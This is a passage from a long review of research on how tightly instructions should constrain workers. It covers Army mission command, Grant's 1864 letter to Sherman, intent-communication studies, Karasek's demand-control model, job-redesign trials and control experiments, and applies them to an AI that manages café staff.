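The Army also wants detailed orders and tighter control when several units have to act together within a short time, for example to breach an obstacle or cross a river. A pursuit needs much less coordination and offers more chances for initiative. The right level of detail can change within one operation. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise timing, but the plan for fighting on the ground afterwards needs less detail.

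Commanders also consider risk, legal and ethical ambiguity, and how well trained and trusted the unit is. Even in a tightly controlled operation, subordinates have to use initiative when their orders stop making sense. The Army may fix the method and timing in a directive, but it still allows subordinates to depart from them.

### Grant's order to Sherman

In the spring of 1864 Ulysses S. Grant, who commanded the Union armies in the American Civil War, wanted them all to advance together. On April 4 he wrote to William T. Sherman, who faced a Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston. Grant reprints the letter in *The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant*.

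| In the letter | What Grant fixed | What he left to Sherman |
|---|---|---|
| All the armies will work together, "somewhat towards a common centre" | The purpose of the whole campaign | How his own part could best serve it |
| Plans, and in most cases troop numbers, for the other Union forces | What Sherman could expect from others | What use to make of this |
| "to move against Johnston's army, to break it up" | The opponent and the result | The route, and when and where to fight |
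| Go as far as possible into the enemy's interior | The general direction | How far, and to which places |
| Do all possible damage to "their war resources" | The kind of target | Which targets, and in what order |
| "leave you free to execute it in your own way" | Nothing | The method |
| Send a plan of operations as early as possible | A duty to report back | The plan itself |
| Be ready by April 25 if possible, but wait for the order to move | The start | The preparations |

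Grant used most of the letter to explain what the other armies would do, and gave Sherman's task in one 37-word sentence. He kept control of the starting date, which all the armies had to share. He didn't mention Atlanta, although he names it in his memoirs as one of Sherman's objectives. He also didn't say whether Sherman should put Johnston's army or the enemy's resources first.

Sherman replied on April 9 that Grant's letters "suit me exactly" (official records, *Series I Volume XXXII-III Serial 59*). The next day he sent his plan, in which he promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant's letter doesn't list that as a task. Sherman either worked it out from the common plan or remembered it from their conversations, and by writing it down he let Grant check that they agreed.

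The letter was brief largely because of those conversations. Grant says in his official report that he did not write more specific instructions because he had talked the campaign over with Sherman and was satisfied that Sherman understood it. Someone who imitates the letter without first having such conversations may only produce vague instructions.

Grant wrote differently to Benjamin Butler, whom he had only just met. He told Butler to take City Point in Virginia, entrench at once and stay close to the south bank of the James River, and left him the "minor details". He gave Banks troop numbers for particular stretches of territory, but let him choose his route to Mobile because Banks knew the Gulf coast better. Familiarity may not be the only reason Grant wrote differently to Butler, since Butler's force also had to link up with the army Grant accompanied.

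Sherman captured Atlanta that September. The letter probably helped, but he also had the larger army, and nobody can know how he would have done with stricter orders.

### A test of whether intent gets across

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested whether officers could apply their commander's intent when the plan no longer fitted. The participants were the battalion commander and four company commanders from each of four U.S. Army battalions. Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, adds that the company commanders thought they were only practising how to write orders.

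Each battalion commander received an order from the level above to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

An investigator read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the enemy had stopped the companies from completing their mission, but the companies could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the companies had succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The researchers judged that the intent statement contained enough information to help in both cases. Each battalion commander said what he expected his company commanders to do, and they thought aloud on video as they made their own decisions.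 He then watched the videos and judged whether their decisions matched his expectations.

The 16 company commanders each faced two events, making 32 decisions in all. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of these (53%) as matches. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the same answer by accident. In another three, the decision differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, only 11 of the 32 decisions matched (34%).

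The two levels received the same reports, so local information can't explain the mismatches. That leaves the difference in aims and the subordinate's own errors, which are the two quantities that count against discretion in the formal models. Both were large here, even though all the officers belonged to the same profession and had spent two weeks planning the same operation.

Company commanders who matched their battalion commander's intent first established where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the intent statement, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who missed it generally didn't refer to the statement. Some kept to their assigned mission after events elsewhere had made it the wrong one, and some waited for more information. One wanted to move his company when there wasn't time before the enemy attacked. Sometimes the battalion and company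 commanders disagreed about what a doctrinal term meant, and Shattuck gives "delay" as an example of a word that could cause a wrong decision in this way. Company commanders had served under their battalion commander for one week to 21 months, but those who had served longer showed no clear advantage.

Shattuck and Woods also found fault with the intent statements. At the time, the Army taught commanders to include a method, and many described it so specifically that the statement allowed only one route to the goal. When the enemy blocked that route, the statement was of little use. The Army's 2019 manual calls for key tasks instead of a method.

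The study covers only 32 decisions, and they weren't independent, because officers from the same battalion worked from the same order. Even if they had been independent, a strict match rate of 34% would be compatible with a true rate between about 20% and 52%. Shattuck and Woods had no comparison group that received detailed orders or lacked an intent statement, so they can't show whether stating the intent helped. They also measured agreement with the battalion commander, who may not always have had the best answer. The result does show that a writer can't assume a clear statement of intent will lead the reader to the intended choice.

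### The back-brief

The Army usually addresses misunderstanding by having subordinates explain the order in their own words. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to do this. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission, the commander's intent, their tasks and the desired end state. In a back-brief, they explain in detail how they plan to do the job, including routes, timings, risks and any resources they still need. The commander can then correct a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it.

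Asking people whether they understand an order works less well than asking them to restate it, because the first request is easier to answer with a polite yes. Payne retells a story about a brigade commander in Afghanistan who ended a briefing by asking everyone whether they understood. They all said yes, then started asking for clarification as soon as he left the room. Payne blames their fear of speaking up.

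The company commanders in Shattuck and Woods's study had briefed their orders back, yet most of their decisions still didn't match their commander's intent by the strict count. A person can describe a plan accurately without knowing what the commander would want if it failed. Shattuck and Woods therefore suggest checking understanding with hypothetical situations. Shattuck adds that Army schools taught officers to write intent statements but gave them almost no practice in communicating, interpreting or implementing them.

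For the café, an AI might ask, "What would you do if the bread didn't arrive?" Two workers can both repeat "40 sandwiches by 11:30" correctly, even though one would close the lunch counter and the other would buy rolls next door. A surprising answer may mean that the worker misunderstood or that the AI left something out. Answering takes the worker's time, so the AI should ask only when a wrong guess would do real harm. The same comparison could also be used to test an AI's directives.

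### Why officers fall back on detailed control

U.S. Army leaders admit that they often don't follow their own doctrine. "We preach Mission Command, but we don't necessarily practice it", said Mark Milley, then chief of staff, in remarks that the Army published while it was preparing the 2019 manual. Stephen Townsend, who then led its training and doctrine command, said that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Inside Defense's *TRADOC chief leaders must take active approach mission command* quotes him as saying that an "alarming number" of people in uniform doubted that the Army practised it consistently. In Army Times' *How changes to mission command will mean soldiers taking risks* (2019), he complained of "too much top down direction", especially in small-unit training and in garrison (daily life on base).

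Some of the confusion came from the Army's own wording. Stenson and Crisco (2019) explain in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that the Army had used "mission command" for a philosophy, a category of military work and the information technology that supported it. In the monograph *Mission Command*, Alexander (2020), an Army major, counts 12 rewrites of three manuals on the subject since 2003.

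Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, two retired colonels, put more weight on incentives. Writing in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, they reviewed 52 student research projects on mission command and found that bureaucracy in garrison was a recurring obstacle. They argue that when something goes wrong, the Army tends to add a checklist and require approval from more people. Soldiers had to fill in a risk-planning worksheet before leisure travel, for example. Senior officers also doubted the experience of those below them and feared that a subordinate's failure would damage their own careers.

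These incentives are lopsided. If a subordinate's free choice turns out badly, everyone can see who made it and who allowed it. Too much control does a little harm to each of the many people who wait for approvals, and nobody investigates that harm.

Micromanagement also depends on distance. Orsi and Mundell point out that it is hard when troops are spread over kilometres of battlefield, but easy when everyone is on the same base. Data links make it easier at a distance. According to Air University's *Mission Command*, senior commanders who watch live feeds feel compelled to step in when a subordinate departs slightly from what they expected, and these interventions erode trust and the habit of deciding locally. An AI manager has no career to protect, but it may have the same constant view of its workers.

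### The limits of doctrine and case histories

The 2019 manual illustrates initiative with the American airborne assault on Sicily in 1943, when high winds scattered 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. The story shows that initiative can rescue a failed plan, but doctrine writers choose stories that illustrate what their army believes, and a single success is little evidence of how often initiative has this effect.

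Other examples count against mission command. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, note that George Custer exercised it at the Little Bighorn, where he and much of his regiment died. They add that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple depended on soldiers holding formation, and would have failed if units within them had made their own decisions. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes how one commander's actions in Korea destroyed the invading North Korean army and then led to the longest retreat in American military history.

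None of these cases has a comparison group. Generals may also give more freedom to officers they already consider capable, as Grant did with Sherman, so good results could come from the officers' ability as much as from the freedom. The officers all worked in an institution that selects people, trains them for years and removes those who do badly.

Hill and Niemi also question the assumption that the person on the spot knows best. Sensors now give distant commanders much of the information that only front-line officers once had, and a staff officer far from the battle may understand a situation best. Hill and Niemi would decide case by case who should have control, which agrees with the formal models. Strategic risk, complex problems and a small number of operations favour control at a higher level, while fast decisions, poor communications and relevant facts that are hard to transmit favour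 a lower one.

### What carries over to an AI

Most recent work on mission command and AI has humans commanding machines, or machines helping human commanders. *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) proposes AI agents for routine staff work, partly because headquarters have grown so large that they put mission command at risk. Another War on the Rocks essay recommends commanding AI agents as subordinates, and warns that the Defense Department's reliance on closed frontier models pushes it towards centralisation. The U.S. Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes an AI that filters battlefield data so that a front-line leader gets only what matters at that moment. This is the closest of the three to a café worker choosing the number after seeing the AI's forecast, because the AI supplies information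 and a person decides.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) assesses which principles of mission command apply to machines. According to the paper, risk acceptance and competence apply, and shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply in some contexts. It rules out mutual trust because a commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine can't trust the commander. The paper considers machines that take orders from humans, so it doesn't establish which principles apply when a machine gives the orders. It does cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow, in which U.S. military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed machines than in teams where machines directed humans.

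An AI manager lacks a commander's power to enforce orders by law, which the Army says sets commanders apart from other leaders and managers. A café worker can quit, and someone an AI hires for a single errand can choose not to turn up. The AI may get some authority from the employer, but it has to earn personal authority, which the Army says comes from experience, reputation, skill, character and example. Explaining the purpose of an instruction therefore has an extra use for an AI, because it gives people a reason to cooperate.

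An AI and the person it instructs also lack shared training. A military order can be short because both sides know the standing procedures and the vocabulary, though Shattuck and Woods still found misunderstandings. A stranger running an errand for an AI may share only a language with it. The AI should leave the method open to such a person but spell out facts and limits that an officer would omit, so an open directive may need to be longer than an order that fixes every step. It could write less to a regular worker as the two develop common habits.

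The Army expects subordinates to show more initiative when they believe the commander trusts them and will support the outcome. Commanders must therefore accept some risk, back people who make honest mistakes in training, and answer for what their subordinates do, since the manual says a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility.

Hepworth and colleagues consider machines well suited to accepting risk because they can quantify it and choose a course of action. But accepting a risk also means that whoever gives the order takes the blame if it goes badly. An AI can't lose its rank or its job, so a worker has little reason to believe it when it says it will take responsibility.

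The AI can still make a narrower promise that the owner has authorised, such as "If you make extra for a coach party, we'll pay for the ingredients up to £80, and any waste won't count against you." The worker can check later whether the owner kept it. If the owner hasn't agreed to bear that cost, the AI shouldn't tell the worker to use their own judgement as though the cost were covered, because the worker would carry the risk.

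## Surveys, cohort studies and job redesign trials on control at work

Armies judge an order by its result, and the researchers who built the formal models mostly judged discretion by how far the result missed a target. Workplace researchers have also asked what discretion does to the person who has it. They have compared the health of workers with more and less job control, and in a few trials have given some workers more control to see what changed.

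### Karasek's demand-control model

Much of this research uses a model from Karasek's *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (1979), which he tested on survey data from the United States and Sweden. He thought earlier researchers had reached contradictory results because they studied either the pressures of a job or the freedom it allows, but rarely both. For example, one team had found that executives and assembly-line workers could both have stressful jobs, but couldn't explain why the two groups differed in job satisfaction.

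Karasek's American data came from a 1972 survey. His demands scale had seven items, including whether the job requires working very fast or very hard, whether there is enough time, and whether the worker faces conflicting demands. His control scale, which he called decision latitude, had eight items. Four covered decision authority, including freedom to decide how to work and a say over what happens. The other four covered skill, including whether the job requires creativity and learning new things.

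Karasek combined skill use and decision authority into one control score because they usually go together (the correlation was 0.48). A worker with varied, skilled work can therefore get a middling score without having much say in decisions. For an AI that gives instructions, decision authority matters more, because leaving a choice open to the worker changes that authority immediately.

Demands and control were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11 in the American data. Many people therefore have demanding jobs with little control, or undemanding jobs with a lot of control. Splitting each scale into high and low gives four types of job.

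| Job type | Demands | Control | In the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-strain | High | Low | A lunch rush in which the AI dictates every step |
| Active | High | High | The same rush, with the worker running the counter |
| Passive | Low | Low | A quiet afternoon of wiping tables on a fixed schedule |
| Low-strain | Low | High | A quiet afternoon in which the worker decides what needs doing |

Karasek predicted that people in high-strain jobs would have the most symptoms of mental strain. He also predicted that active jobs would lead people to develop new ways of behaving, at work and outside it, while people in passive jobs would become less active and do less problem-solving.

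The results on strain matched Karasek's prediction. Among American men, 43% of those in the tenth of jobs with the most strain had severe symptoms of depression, compared with 17% in the tenth with the least. In Sweden the figures were 30% and 11%. Karasek left women out because other research suggested that housework complicated the link between their jobs and their mental health. In the American data, the common occupations he found with high demands and low control were assembly workers, garment stitchers, freight handlers, nurse's aides and telephone operators.

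The Swedish researchers interviewed the same men in 1968 and 1974. Symptoms tended to increase among men whose jobs had become more strained, while exhaustion and depression declined among those whose jobs had become less strained. A fixed trait such as a gloomy temperament can't easily explain these changes, but a man who becomes depressed for other reasons may start to see his job differently.

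Karasek also had outside experts' ratings of Swedish jobs, which gave roughly the same results as the workers' own answers. The experts rated how much education each occupation required, and the Swedish questionnaire measured control in a similar way, by the training a job needed and how repetitive it was. The expert ratings therefore show that the pattern for skill is more than a matter of perception, but they provide little evidence about having a say at work.

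### Whether control helps everyone or softens high demands

Control might reduce strain by the same amount in every job, or it might mainly protect people in demanding jobs, which researchers call buffering. It might also have no effect. The made-up figures below show the percentage of workers with symptoms in each case.

| Job type | Control helps equally in every job | Control softens high demands | Control has no effect |
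|---|---|---|---|
| Low-strain | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Passive | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Active | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| High-strain | 30 | 30 | 20 |

More control over their work might help café workers equally at all times, preventing symptoms in, say, 10 out of every 100 whether the café is busy or quiet. Or it might help only when demands are high, preventing symptoms in 15 out of 100 during a rush and in nobody on a quiet afternoon. In the second case, an AI manager would have little health reason to loosen its instructions when the café is quiet.

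Karasek defined strain as the excess of demands over control. He called this an interaction, but subtracting control from demands implies that control reduces strain by the same amount however high the demands are. He acknowledged that researchers often can't distinguish this additive pattern from an interaction in data. When he tested for effects beyond the additive ones, he found "only moderate evidence" in the symptoms of strain. Job dissatisfaction showed a much clearer interaction, partly because people in passive jobs, with low demands and low control, were also dissatisfied.

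*Job control mediates change in a work reorganization intervention for stress reduction* (Bond and Bunce, 2001) cites a 1991 study by Dwyer and Ganster in which more control went with less absence only when demands were high, a result that fits buffering better. The paper also cites a 1999 review by Terry and Jimmieson, who reported "consistent evidence" that people with more control have less anxiety, psychological distress and burnout. The review supports a link between control and mental health but doesn't settle whether demands change the strength of that link.

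More control may also stop helping at some point. Karasek saw signs that symptoms level off or rise among people who already have a lot of control. He expected broad new responsibilities to increase the strain on managers, and workers in the lowest-status jobs to benefit most.

### Heart disease

Heart disease is a useful test of the model because hospitals and death registries record it, so researchers don't have to rely on how people say they feel. *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease* (Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues, 2012) pooled individual records from 13 cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, in seven European countries. The participants were 197,473 workers with no diagnosed coronary heart disease, who answered questions about their jobs between 1985 and 2006. Over an average of seven and a half years, 2,358 of them had a first heart attack or died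 of coronary disease.

Kivimäki and colleagues classed a worker as having job strain if their demands score was above the median for their cohort and their control score was below it. About 15% met both conditions. After adjustment for age and sex, workers with job strain had these events at a rate 23% higher than other workers (hazard ratio 1.23, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.37).

The difference is small in absolute terms. Across the cohorts, about 16 in every 10,000 workers had an event each year, so at a ratio of 1.23, 10,000 workers with job strain would have roughly three or four extra events a year. If strain causes the whole difference, it accounts for 3.4% of cases. Kivimäki and colleagues compare this with a different study's estimate of 36% for smoking.

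Earlier estimates were higher, partly because researchers are more likely to publish striking results. The hazard ratio was 1.43 in the three cohorts with published findings on strain and heart disease, and 1.16 in the ten without. *Is job strain a major source of cardiovascular disease risk?* (2004) concluded that most studies probably underestimated the effect. That could still be true of individual studies, since someone who answers one questionnaire and then moves to a calmer job is still counted as strained. But the lower ratio in the unpublished cohorts makes a large effect less likely.

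The choice of questions also matters. *The association between study characteristics and outcome* (2012), a review of 71 studies of job stress and cardiovascular disease, found that studies using a heavily altered version of the standard questionnaire had estimates 43% higher on average than studies using the original. So it is unsafe to compare results from two versions as if they measured the same thing.

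### Social class, self-report and the comparison group

People in low-control jobs often have less money and education than people in high-control jobs, both of which can affect health in other ways. When Kivimäki and colleagues also adjusted for socioeconomic status, the hazard ratio fell from 1.23 to 1.17, so class could explain about a quarter of the extra risk. Class probably doesn't explain all of it, because they also found an association within each of the high, intermediate and low socioeconomic groups. But these groups are broad, and a supervisor and a junior clerk might both count as intermediate while differing in pay and housing as well as in control.

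Adjustment can also remove too much. If lower-status jobs damage health partly because they give people less control, then holding status constant hides some of the effect researchers want to measure. The figure of 1.17 is therefore not necessarily more accurate than 1.23.

Self-reports can also bias the results. An anxious person may rate the same job as more demanding than a calm colleague does, and also report more symptoms. This could create a link between strain and depression even if the job had no effect. The bias affects findings on heart disease less directly because the diagnoses come from hospital records, although the workers still rated their own jobs.

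Undiagnosed illness can also change a person's job. People sometimes cut their hours in the years before a heart attack, which would make their jobs look less demanding and hide a real effect. Kivimäki and colleagues checked for this by excluding events in the first three years of follow-up, and the hazard ratio rose to 1.31.

None of these checks isolates the effect of control, because they compare high-strain workers with everyone else. In the made-up table, high-strain workers do worse than the average of the other three groups even in the last column, where control has no effect, because their demands are high. The hazard ratio of 1.23 for job strain is therefore not an estimate of the effect of gaining or losing control. Bond and Bunce cite a study of London civil servants in which low control predicted new reports of heart disease, but control tends to rise with seniority, so class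 may confound that result too.

### Trials that gave workers more control

Trials can deal with many of these problems because researchers change the job and observe the effects. In *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) studied operators of computer-controlled assembly machines. Under the more common arrangement, which they call specialist control, operators ran and monitored the machines, and engineers or other specialists handled problems. Under operator control, the operators handled most problems themselves.

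After the change to operator control, the machines had less downtime, especially in what Wall and colleagues call high-variance systems, where problems are harder to predict. Operators also found the work itself more satisfying and felt less pressure, even though they were responsible for more.

This fits the basic rule for delegation, since an operator has few surprises to handle on a predictable machine. For an AI manager, the closest equivalent is letting a worker fix a jammed oven without waiting for a reply. But operator control also gave people broader responsibilities and more chance to use their skills, so we can't credit the gains to looser instructions alone.

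Bond and Bunce studied 97 administrative employees in six units of a British government department whose staff had said they felt under stress. The researchers matched the units by size and randomly assigned three to the programme and three to a comparison group that carried on as before.

Twelve volunteers from the programme units formed a committee, which met five times over three months. They chose to give people more control over how work was assigned, how the unit consulted its members, and how people got informal feedback. Every programme unit adopted a procedure that let all its members comment on how their tasks were grouped, assigned and carried out. In one unit, the administrative assistants began meeting briefly each morning to divide the day's work among themselves. One unit also introduced a short email form for asking a supervisor how a task had gone.

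Bond and Bunce measured the results a year after the first questionnaire.

| Average score | Programme units, before → after | Comparison units, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Job control (higher is more) | 10.3 → 12.7 | 10.9 → 10.7 |
| Mental ill-health (lower is better) | 57.6 → 52.3 | 53.2 → 59.0 |
| Days of sick leave a year | 3.2 → 2.0 | 3.0 → 3.4 |
| Own rating of performance, out of 7 | 4.6 → 5.4 | 5.1 → 4.7 |
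| Job satisfaction (higher is better) | 78.8 → 78.0 | 82.8 → 81.7 |

Mental ill-health in the programme units improved by about 11 points relative to the comparison units, a large difference given that individuals' scores had a standard deviation of about 13 at the start. Half of the difference came from the comparison units getting worse during what staff described as an unusually busy period under a new government. The programme may have protected people when demands were high, as buffering predicts, but the trial didn't vary demands. Job satisfaction hardly changed in either group.

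Only 53 of the 97 participants appear in the questionnaire results. (Bond and Bunce report dropout rates of 56% and 53% for the two groups, but by their own counts these are the shares who stayed.) The sick leave figures are more reliable, because they come from personnel records and cover 89 people. But the trial compared just three units with three others, so a new supervisor in one of them could have affected the result.

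Bond and Bunce then tested whether the increase in control explained the improvements. After they adjusted for it, the remaining differences between the groups in mental health, sick leave and self-rated performance were small and no longer statistically significant. We would expect this if control was the cause. But people rated their control and their mental health in the same questionnaire, so someone who felt better for another reason might have rated both higher. Serving on a committee, talking more with colleagues and getting quicker feedback could each also have helped.

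Earlier trials had weaker results. Bond and Bunce found only a few that had both a comparison group and a follow-up period:

- Susan Jackson required managers to hold staff meetings at least twice a month. Mental health had improved three months after the programme ended, but not after six.
- Toby Wall and other colleagues set up self-managing work groups in a factory, in a trial published in 1986. Workers found the work itself more satisfying 30 months later.
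- Paul Landsbergis and Eleanor Vivona-Vaughan used a staff-led approach much like Bond and Bunce's, and none of their stress measures improved.

Bond and Bunce think their programme worked because staff helped to design it, but Landsbergis and Vivona-Vaughan's trial is evidence that involving staff in the design isn't enough. Bond, Flaxman and Bunce (2008), in *The influence of psychological flexibility on work redesign*, also found benefits in a call centre, where instructions are often tight. Giving workers more control improved their mental health and reduced absence compared with a control group. The benefits were greater for people with more psychological flexibility, roughly the ability to keep pursuing one's goals despite unwelcome thoughts and feelings. A trial can therefore show an average benefit even if some people gain little from having more choices.

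### How much leadership people want AI to have

These trials took place before AI managers existed, and people may feel differently about control when software holds it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked 289 American adults in 2026 about AI agents in 45 situations, in work and everyday life. When asked how much they would want the AI to take the lead if they and the AI worked as a team, they gave an average answer of 2.65 on a five-point scale. They rated how much collaboration the tasks needed higher, at 3.24.

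Participants also trusted an AI agent working alone (3.02) less than a human worker (3.41) or a human-AI team (3.43). They already used AI, and 62% had a positive attitude towards it, so the general public might want AI to lead even less.

They insisted less on control in their written answers. About 48% described the AI carrying out the task itself, and only 9% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override its work. Some people may have taken that right for granted. One participant wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes."

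The same paper describes a survey by Shao and colleagues covering 844 work tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human agency than experts thought technically necessary. Both surveys concern AI that helps people with their own tasks, not AI that assigns them work.

Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, surveyed 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well. The tasks most exposed to AI, meaning those it could plausibly do or greatly speed up, tended to be the ones that gave workers a sense of agency or happiness. The researchers measured exposure using patents, so it reflects what AI might do rather than what employers have done with it. They also asked 197 developers what traits they would build into AI for these tasks. Developers emphasised polite,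 strict and imaginative systems, while workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. If developers bring this preference for strictness to AI managers, those managers may give tighter instructions than workers want.

There is less evidence from people whose work AI already directs. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. In healthcare, the AI made suggestions and clinicians decided. In finance, the software approved or refused loans, and bankers had to explain its decisions to customers. In management, the AI scheduled staff or made recommendations that everyone came to treat as the expected choice. People can therefore treat an AI's suggestion as an order even if its wording leaves them free to ignore it.

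Lee and colleagues use the term accountability-authority asymmetry for cases where workers must answer for a decision an AI made. In the café, this would happen if the AI fixed the number of sandwiches at 40 and the worker had to face customers when the sandwiches ran out. Such a worker has little control and an extra demand, which moves the job towards high strain. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, and only five of the participants worked in management.

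### From whole jobs to single instructions

The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work from the International Labour Organization, explains that the demand-control model was developed for chronic sources of stress. When workers rate how much say they have, they are summing up months of experience. None of these studies measured the effect of changing one message from "Make 40 sandwiches" to "Make enough for lunch", and dividing a hazard ratio by the number of instructions in a year wouldn't estimate that effect.

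Instructions that are reasonable individually can still add up to a high-strain job. Suppose an AI makes 50 decisions in a shift, and for each one a fixed instruction would be slightly more accurate than the worker's choice. If it considers each decision separately, it will fix all 50 and leave the worker with nothing to decide. The harm comes from the combination, so the AI would have to track both how much it has fixed over a shift or a week and how hard it was pushing the worker during that time.

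The case for looser instructions is strongest in demanding work. High-strain jobs are the worst for workers whether control helps equally in every job or mainly reduces the harm from high demands, so an AI that can't tell which pattern holds should still avoid combining heavy demands with tight instructions. An AI manager often sets both, so it can also slow the pace or send another person to help. In quiet periods, it is less certain that more control benefits health, although Karasek found that people in passive jobs were dissatisfied too.

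But people have little time to decide during a rush. One solution is to let them choose beforehand, as the administrative assistants did at their morning meetings. At 10:30 the café's workers could agree who will serve, who will make sandwiches and when each will take a break, so that at noon they would be following a fixed plan they had made themselves.

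## Laboratory experiments on how people respond to tight and loose instructions

A laboratory experiment can change one instruction and keep everything else the same, whereas job redesign trials change many things at once. But laboratory experiments usually involve students, small sums of money and artificial tasks.

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on tight instructions. The experiment tested whether requiring a minimum amount of work can lead people to do less than they would have done without the requirement.

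### The hidden-costs game

Two strangers play the game, one as the principal and the other as the worker. The worker starts with 120 points, which are worth money, and the principal starts with none. The worker decides how many points to give up, and the principal receives two points for each one. If the worker gives 40, each ends up with 80. A purely selfish worker gives nothing. Giving points stands for effort, which burdens the worker less than it benefits the employer.

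The principal can set a minimum that the worker must give or let the worker choose freely. Setting a minimum costs nothing, so a principal who expects workers to be selfish should always do it. Falk and Kosfeld ran separate versions with minimums of 5, 10 and 20. Before learning the principal's choice, each worker stated how much they would give with and without the minimum, so the two averages below come from the same workers.

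| Minimum available | Principals who imposed it | Average given with the minimum | Average given without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 29% | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 48% | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Most principals set no minimum for the worker, and on average they earned more by doing so. The smallest minimum reduced the average gift the most, by half.

A minimum forces selfish people to give more, but it can also make generous people give less, which is its hidden cost. Suppose half of the workers would freely give 40 points and the other half nothing, for an average of 20. A minimum of 10 raises the selfish half to 10. If the generous half drop to 35, the average still rises to 22.5. If they drop to 20, the average falls to 15. A minimum of 5 gets very little out of selfish workers but may offend generous ones as much as a higher minimum does, which would explain why it did so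 badly.

The worker in this game has no local information and can't make a mistake. Under the basic rule for delegation, leaving the choice open would have no benefit, because the rule assumes that people work equally well however the AI words the instruction. Falk and Kosfeld's result suggests that a tight instruction can also reduce goodwill.

### Replications and related experiments

*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) later repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants from different student pools. Some people gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, but the loss was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of forcing others to give more.

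Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked participants how motivated they would feel in imaginary work situations. The answers resembled those that Falk and Kosfeld had collected, even though behaviour in the game differed between the two studies. To investigate this, they ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose. In this version, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed its benefits. People may therefore overstate in a questionnaire how much less they would do under a strict manager, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys on AI managers too.

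*Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) reviews several later experiments in which the effect of control also depended on the setting. Fewer people reduced their effort in response to control in online experiments than in laboratory ones, and this reaction disappeared when workers saw the control as legitimate. Even weak monitoring reduced effort when workers had social ties to whoever monitored them. In a field experiment by Holger Herz and Christian Zihlmann, workers who already enjoyed the task reacted worst, and performance also fell in parts of the job that nobody monitored. An AI that monitors only how many sandwiches a worker makes could get the right number and miss a decline in their quality.

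Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's own experiment gave workers a real but dull task. They had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 on-screen sliders to their exact midpoints, and the worker and principal each earned 12 points per correct slider. In one condition, a human principal could impose a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the version, and a worker who missed it earned nothing for that round. Over five rounds, workers placed more sliders correctly when the principal imposed a minimum, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The size of the minimum made no detectable difference.

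These workers were paid for every slider, so they had a selfish reason to work hard with or without a minimum. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, any effort above the minimum was a gift, and a worker who withheld it kept more money. Most jobs fall between these two cases. A café worker gets the same wage for a careful sandwich as for a careless one, but may lose the job after enough careless ones. The slider result is also weaker evidence about cause than it first appears, because the principals chose when to impose the minimum and the first round alone showed no detectable effect.

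### Why people keep decisions they should hand over

Feelings about control can also lead people who give instructions to delegate too little. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested this in *The Lure of Authority* with a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model of initiative.

A principal and a worker have to choose one of 36 cards. One card is face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one pays the principal 40 points, another pays the worker 40, and the other 33 pay nothing. The principal first decides whether to keep authority over the choice or give it to the worker. Each player then chooses an effort from 0 to 100, which is their percentage chance of seeing what every card is worth. Finally, the player without authority recommends a card, and the player with authority picks one.

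In two of the four versions, the worker's favourite card pays the principal 35 points, only five fewer than the principal's own favourite. A principal who hands over authority loses little if the worker picks that card, and gains from the worker's extra effort. According to the theory, every principal in these versions should delegate, but principals did so only 35.5% of the time in one version and 42.7% in the other. Those who delegated earned 30% more than those who kept control in the first version and 45% more in the second.

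Pessimism about the workers doesn't explain why principals kept authority. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they expected the worker to try, and used the answers to calculate each principal's expected earnings. By these estimates, principals would have done better by delegating in 68% of the cases where they kept authority in one version of the experiment, and in 92% in the other. Inexperience wasn't the main reason either. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time in the last 25 rounds.

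Fehr and colleagues think that people dislike being overruled. A principal who delegates gets 35 points from the worker's favourite card, whether or not the principal knows where the better card is. But principals who knew, and saw the worker pick the favourite anyway, were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had learned nothing. Anticipated regret could also produce this behaviour, because a principal who kept authority would never see the worker pass over the better card.

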